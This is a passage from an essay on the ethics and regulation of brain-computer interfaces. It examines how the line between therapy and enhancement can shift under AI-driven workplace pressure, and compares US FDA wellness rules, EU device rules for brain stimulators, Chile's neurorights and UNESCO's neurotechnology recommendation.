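A defender of the line could accept all this and still object that the table measures danger but not whether someone has a good reason to face it. Harrell's decoder and the healthy woman's implant may both score 4, even though his restores his voice and hers gives her a faster keyboard. Bublitz and colleagues make a similar argument. They see no pressing need for non-medical implants and think the risks outweigh what society would lose by waiting. Someone who believes people must augment themselves to keep up with AI would dispute that.

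The reply is good, but it uses the line for a different purpose. The line can help us decide whether a known risk is worth taking, but we can't use it to identify which devices are risky. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* prefers restorative therapies to enhancement, yet concedes that stimulation for depression already changes mood circuits, and that no practical obstacle separates it from "nudging" people's behaviour. Bublitz and colleagues don't rely on medical purpose alone either. They limit their moratorium to invasive devices, partly because these tend to be more powerful, so it would stop the healthy woman's read-out implant but leave the attention headset to other rules.

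Richter comes closer to asking about autonomy directly, because his principle allows a device to take over decisions only if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. He has patients in mind, but the principle doesn't require a diagnosis. A healthy worker could apply it to her headset by asking whether wearing it gives her more or less control over her working day.

### When an unaided person counts as impaired

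The line between therapy and enhancement can also move. Suppose a memory implant raises everyone who gets it from a score of 100 to a score of 150. When few people have one, a person who scores 100 is normal and the implant is an enhancement. Once 84% of people have one, the average is 142, and a person who still scores 100 is about 2.3 standard deviations below it, even though her memory hasn't changed. That is slightly further below average than a healthy child had to be before Eli Lilly could market growth hormone for them. People's natural memories actually differ, which would spread the scores out, so even more people would need implants before she fell that far behind.

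Work could have a similar effect even if nobody else had an implant. Suppose employers redesign office jobs around AI systems, so that each worker must check 200 documents an hour. A healthy person can check only 40, so she would fail at every office job she applied for, and a doctor might begin to describe her slowness as a condition. This has already happened with reading. A child who struggles to learn to read has an obvious difficulty in a modern school, but would have had none in a village where nobody could read.

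Whether the implant would then become a therapy depends on how we define the line:

| Definition | Could an unaided, healthy person come to count as impaired? |
|---|---|
| What the medical profession accepts | Yes, as soon as doctors agree to treat her |
| Normal function, measured against people as they are now | Yes, if enough people augment themselves |
| Normal function, measured against unaided people | No |
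| Diagnosable disease | Yes, if doctors recognise a new disorder, unless a disease must involve a fault in the body or mind |
| Erler and Müller's definition | Yes, if "normal" means what most people can do at the time |
| Welfarist definition | It doesn't matter, because the implant counts as an enhancement whenever it makes her life go better |

A defender of normal function would probably measure people against unaided human beings, because Boorse's standard concerns how bodies work, and the number of people who have bought a device has little to do with that. This would stop the line from moving as devices spread. But in a society where nobody could work without an implant, a woman who lacked one would count as healthy and be owed no treatment, even though she had lost most of her fair share of opportunity. Daniels wanted health care to protect that share, so his reason for drawing the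 line would conflict with where he drew it.

Under definitions based on disease, what counts as therapy changes when the list of diseases changes. Richter gives an example from psychiatry that bears on the woman whose implant lifted her mood at a funeral. The diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use once excluded bereavement from major depression, but the 2013 edition removed the exclusion. A grieving person could therefore receive a diagnosis that the previous edition would have ruled out. An implant that relieved that person's grief could then count as treatment, even if the person thought grief was the right response to a death.

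The welfarist definition avoids the problem of reclassification, but it makes the pressure to enhance harder to see. If nobody will employ someone without an implant, getting one is an enhancement for her, and the definition gives us no reason to object to her circumstances. A welfarist could still object to them on other grounds, such as fairness.

Being classed as impaired might help an unaided person in some ways. A health system might pay for her implant, and doctors would supervise it. In countries where employers must make adjustments for disabled workers, she might have a right to work more slowly, which would let her go without an implant. Disabled critics of medicine have long argued that it is often better to change a workplace than to change the people in it.

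But reclassification could also make it harder for her to refuse. As long as the implant counts as an enhancement, an employer who demands it is asking her to take a risk for the business. If it becomes a therapy, the employer can say she is refusing to treat a condition. Reclassification would also exempt the implant from the moratorium that Bublitz and colleagues propose, which covers only non-medical devices. She would therefore lose that protection when most people had an implant and the pressure on her to get one was greatest.

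### Approval, off-label use and wellness products in the United States

Lawmakers usually draw the line by a product's intended purpose, which depends heavily on what its maker claims it does. American law defines a medical device as something intended to treat or diagnose disease, or to affect "the structure or any function of the body". An attention-stimulating headset could count as a medical device under the second part of this definition even if none of its buyers were ill.

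The American regulator, the FDA, leaves many products for healthy people alone. Its guidance *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version in January, says the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products that make only wellness claims, such as improving concentration, problem-solving or decision-making. A company may also claim that its product helps people manage stress, but the exemption no longer applies if it claims to treat an anxiety disorder. Two companies could therefore sell identical headsets under different rules because they make different claims.

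Under the guidance, the exemption depends on risk as well as purpose. A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. For example, the FDA considers a product that stimulates the nervous system and is marketed as improving memory too risky for the exemption. The attention-stimulating headset would probably be too risky as well. A headset that only read brain activity and was marketed as helping with concentration might qualify, though the FDA stresses that qualifying does not show that a product is safe or that it works.

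A device outside the exemption does not necessarily face strict rules. Bublitz and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the FDA had not yet regulated non-medical neurotechnology, which was subject only to general laws such as consumer protection law. They thought the agency might have authority over implants because implanting them requires surgery, but they found no specific rules for them. The 2026 guidance adds none; it is not binding and mainly explains which products the agency will leave alone.

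The risks the guidance describes are physical, such as burns, infection and the effects of electric current. But a headset could be physically harmless and still report every lapse of attention to its wearer's boss. None of the FDA's questions about risk covers who sets a product's target or who receives its data.

Patients get somewhat better protection once a product counts as a medical device. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that the FDA makes manufacturers specify which parts of a learning algorithm may update themselves and which changes need a new authorisation. This gives a patient with an adaptive stimulator some protection against a company quietly changing how the device affects her, but the FDA offers no such protection to someone wearing an exempt headset.

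Doctors' freedom to use approved products for unapproved purposes, known as off-label use, also weakens the line between therapy and enhancement. If the FDA approves an implant for paralysed people, a surgeon could in principle offer it to the healthy woman, although fear of a lawsuit might discourage most surgeons. She would have a tested device and a doctor with duties towards her. But she can move and speak, and the FDA would have approved the implant by weighing the risk of surgery against the benefit to someone who could do neither.

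Because rules on development would not cover such later uses, some safeguards for autonomy should continue to apply to the device itself. A rule on software updates, for example, could apply to everyone who has the implant, whatever their reason for getting it.

### Brain stimulation in the European Union

European law is much stricter about devices that stimulate the brains of healthy people. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers some products with no medical purpose, including equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. In December 2022 the European Commission (2022) moved this equipment into class III, the highest risk class. According to the European Ombudsman, products in this class face more demanding checks before they can go on sale.

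A company can't avoid these checks by adding a medical purpose to its product. Under the text of the regulation consolidated on 1 January (European Union, 2026), a device with both medical and non-medical purposes must meet both sets of requirements. But a company could apply for a medical purpose alone. *From speculation to regulation* (Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that purely medical stimulators of this kind remain in classes IIa and IIb, although they carry the same risks. A headset that treats depression can therefore be in a lower class than an identical one that improves a healthy worker's mood.

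The Commission reasons that a patient's expected benefit can justify some risk, whereas a healthy user has no medical benefit to set against it. The rules therefore allow non-medical devices to carry only temporary risks that would not need medical or surgical treatment to prevent serious harm, unless the maker can justify an exception. Bublitz and Ligthart (2024), in *The new regulation of non-medical neurotechnologies in the European Union*, treat this threshold and the need for certification before sale as central to the new system. Rethwilm and colleagues object that the threshold ignores probability, so a lasting harm could count against a device even if it were extremely rare.

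They also criticise the evidence behind the decision. Six member states had asked for the change and supplied five references. Rethwilm and colleagues traced the regulation's list of 12 side effects to two closely related publications on the ethics and regulation of cognitive enhancement, neither of which was a safety study. Only five of the 12 appeared in those publications or the other references in connection with the kind of device the regulation covers. The others concerned different techniques, such as deep brain stimulation or neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain activity.

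After a company that makes brain stimulators complained, the Ombudsman recommended that the Commission check whether its evidence was complete and up to date. A scientific committee then assessed 907 sources. According to Rethwilm and colleagues, it found that these techniques are generally safe when trained people use them within established limits, and that serious harms are rare. The committee also said that the effects of frequent, long-term use remain uncertain. An employer might require that kind of use, so the safety finding is less reassuring about the attention headset than about a laboratory experiment.

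The European rules address some of the risks in the four-device table through specific requirements for devices that write to the brain. Makers must limit the settings, provide automatic shut-off and alarms, and reduce both psychological risks and long-term changes in brain function. Bublitz and colleagues think this amounts to a duty to test a device's effects on the mind.

Under the rules, it still doesn't matter who chose the target. If an employer required staff to wear a certified headset that kept them alert through a 12-hour shift, the headset could meet every safety limit and do exactly what the employer wanted. The worker would have to rely on employment law for protection. The 2022 rules also don't cover headsets that only read the brain, and Bublitz and colleagues say the EU put off regulating non-medical implants. Europe therefore had stricter rules for a brain-stimulating headset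 that the healthy woman could take off than for electrodes inside her brain.

This is unlikely to change soon. Casus Consulting's *April in All Other News* (2026), which summarises the minutes of an official meeting in March, reports that the Commission will not alter the list of non-medical products until the EU has adopted a wider reform of its device laws. In August 2026 Rethwilm and colleagues were still arguing against the class III rule. They would prefer stricter requirements for consumers than for trained professionals and researchers. A user's training would be a better guide than the device's purpose to whether they can recognise a problem, but a professional who operates a headset for someone else needs limits too.

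### Neurorights in Chile and the UNESCO recommendation

Chile took a different approach in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect "brain activity and the information derived from it". Such legal protections are often called neurorights. Chileans rejected drafts of a new constitution in 2022 and 2023, so the amended one stayed in force. The protection covers both Harrell and the healthy woman, because it applies to people's brains regardless of why they use a device.

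In 2023, after a complaint about Insight, a consumer headset that records brain activity, Chile's Supreme Court ordered its maker, Emotiv, to delete a former senator's recordings. Yet the country's ordinary law still distinguished medical products from others. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* explains that Insight did not need medical authorisation under the Health Code. A company could therefore sell the headset without the checks a medical device might face, and users had to rely on the courts if the company misused their data.

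A right over brain data limits one of a supplier's powers, and it would help the patient who gave up her recordings because she needed to speak. It offers less protection against write-in devices, because a stimulator could suppress someone's grief without revealing any data. The amendment might still apply, since it protects brain activity as well as the information taken from it, but a court would have to decide whether a treatment the patient had agreed to could violate that protection.

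In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard on the subject. It took effect on 12 November (Smedley, 2025). It has no legal force (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*), but UNESCO asks governments, research organisations and companies to take its provisions into account. Any protection it offers therefore depends on whether they do.

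Bublitz and colleagues report that non-medical use for enhancement was one of the main disagreements between its member states, and that the negotiators left it unresolved. Others have taken clearer positions. In 2025, the Organization of American States endorsed a principle that neurotechnology should be used to improve cognitive abilities only for therapy. China's 2024 guidelines on BCI research allow work on devices that augment healthy people, but call for moderation, strict regulation and a clear benefit.

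The American principle relies entirely on the line, so it shares the line's weaknesses. It would rule out the thought-to-text headset if a faster link to a computer counts as a cognitive improvement, but would permit the mood implant, which scored far higher. It could also become easier to satisfy if doctors began to consider unaided people impaired.

The UNESCO recommendation is weaker but raises some better questions. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that it warns about products that influence behaviour or make people dependent on them, and calls for clearer oversight. A patient can become as dependent on a device as a healthy customer, and often more so. To act on this warning, a government could require every supplier to explain how users can stop using its device, what happens if the company fails and who can change the settings. It would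 not first have to decide whether the healthy woman's implant is an enhancement.
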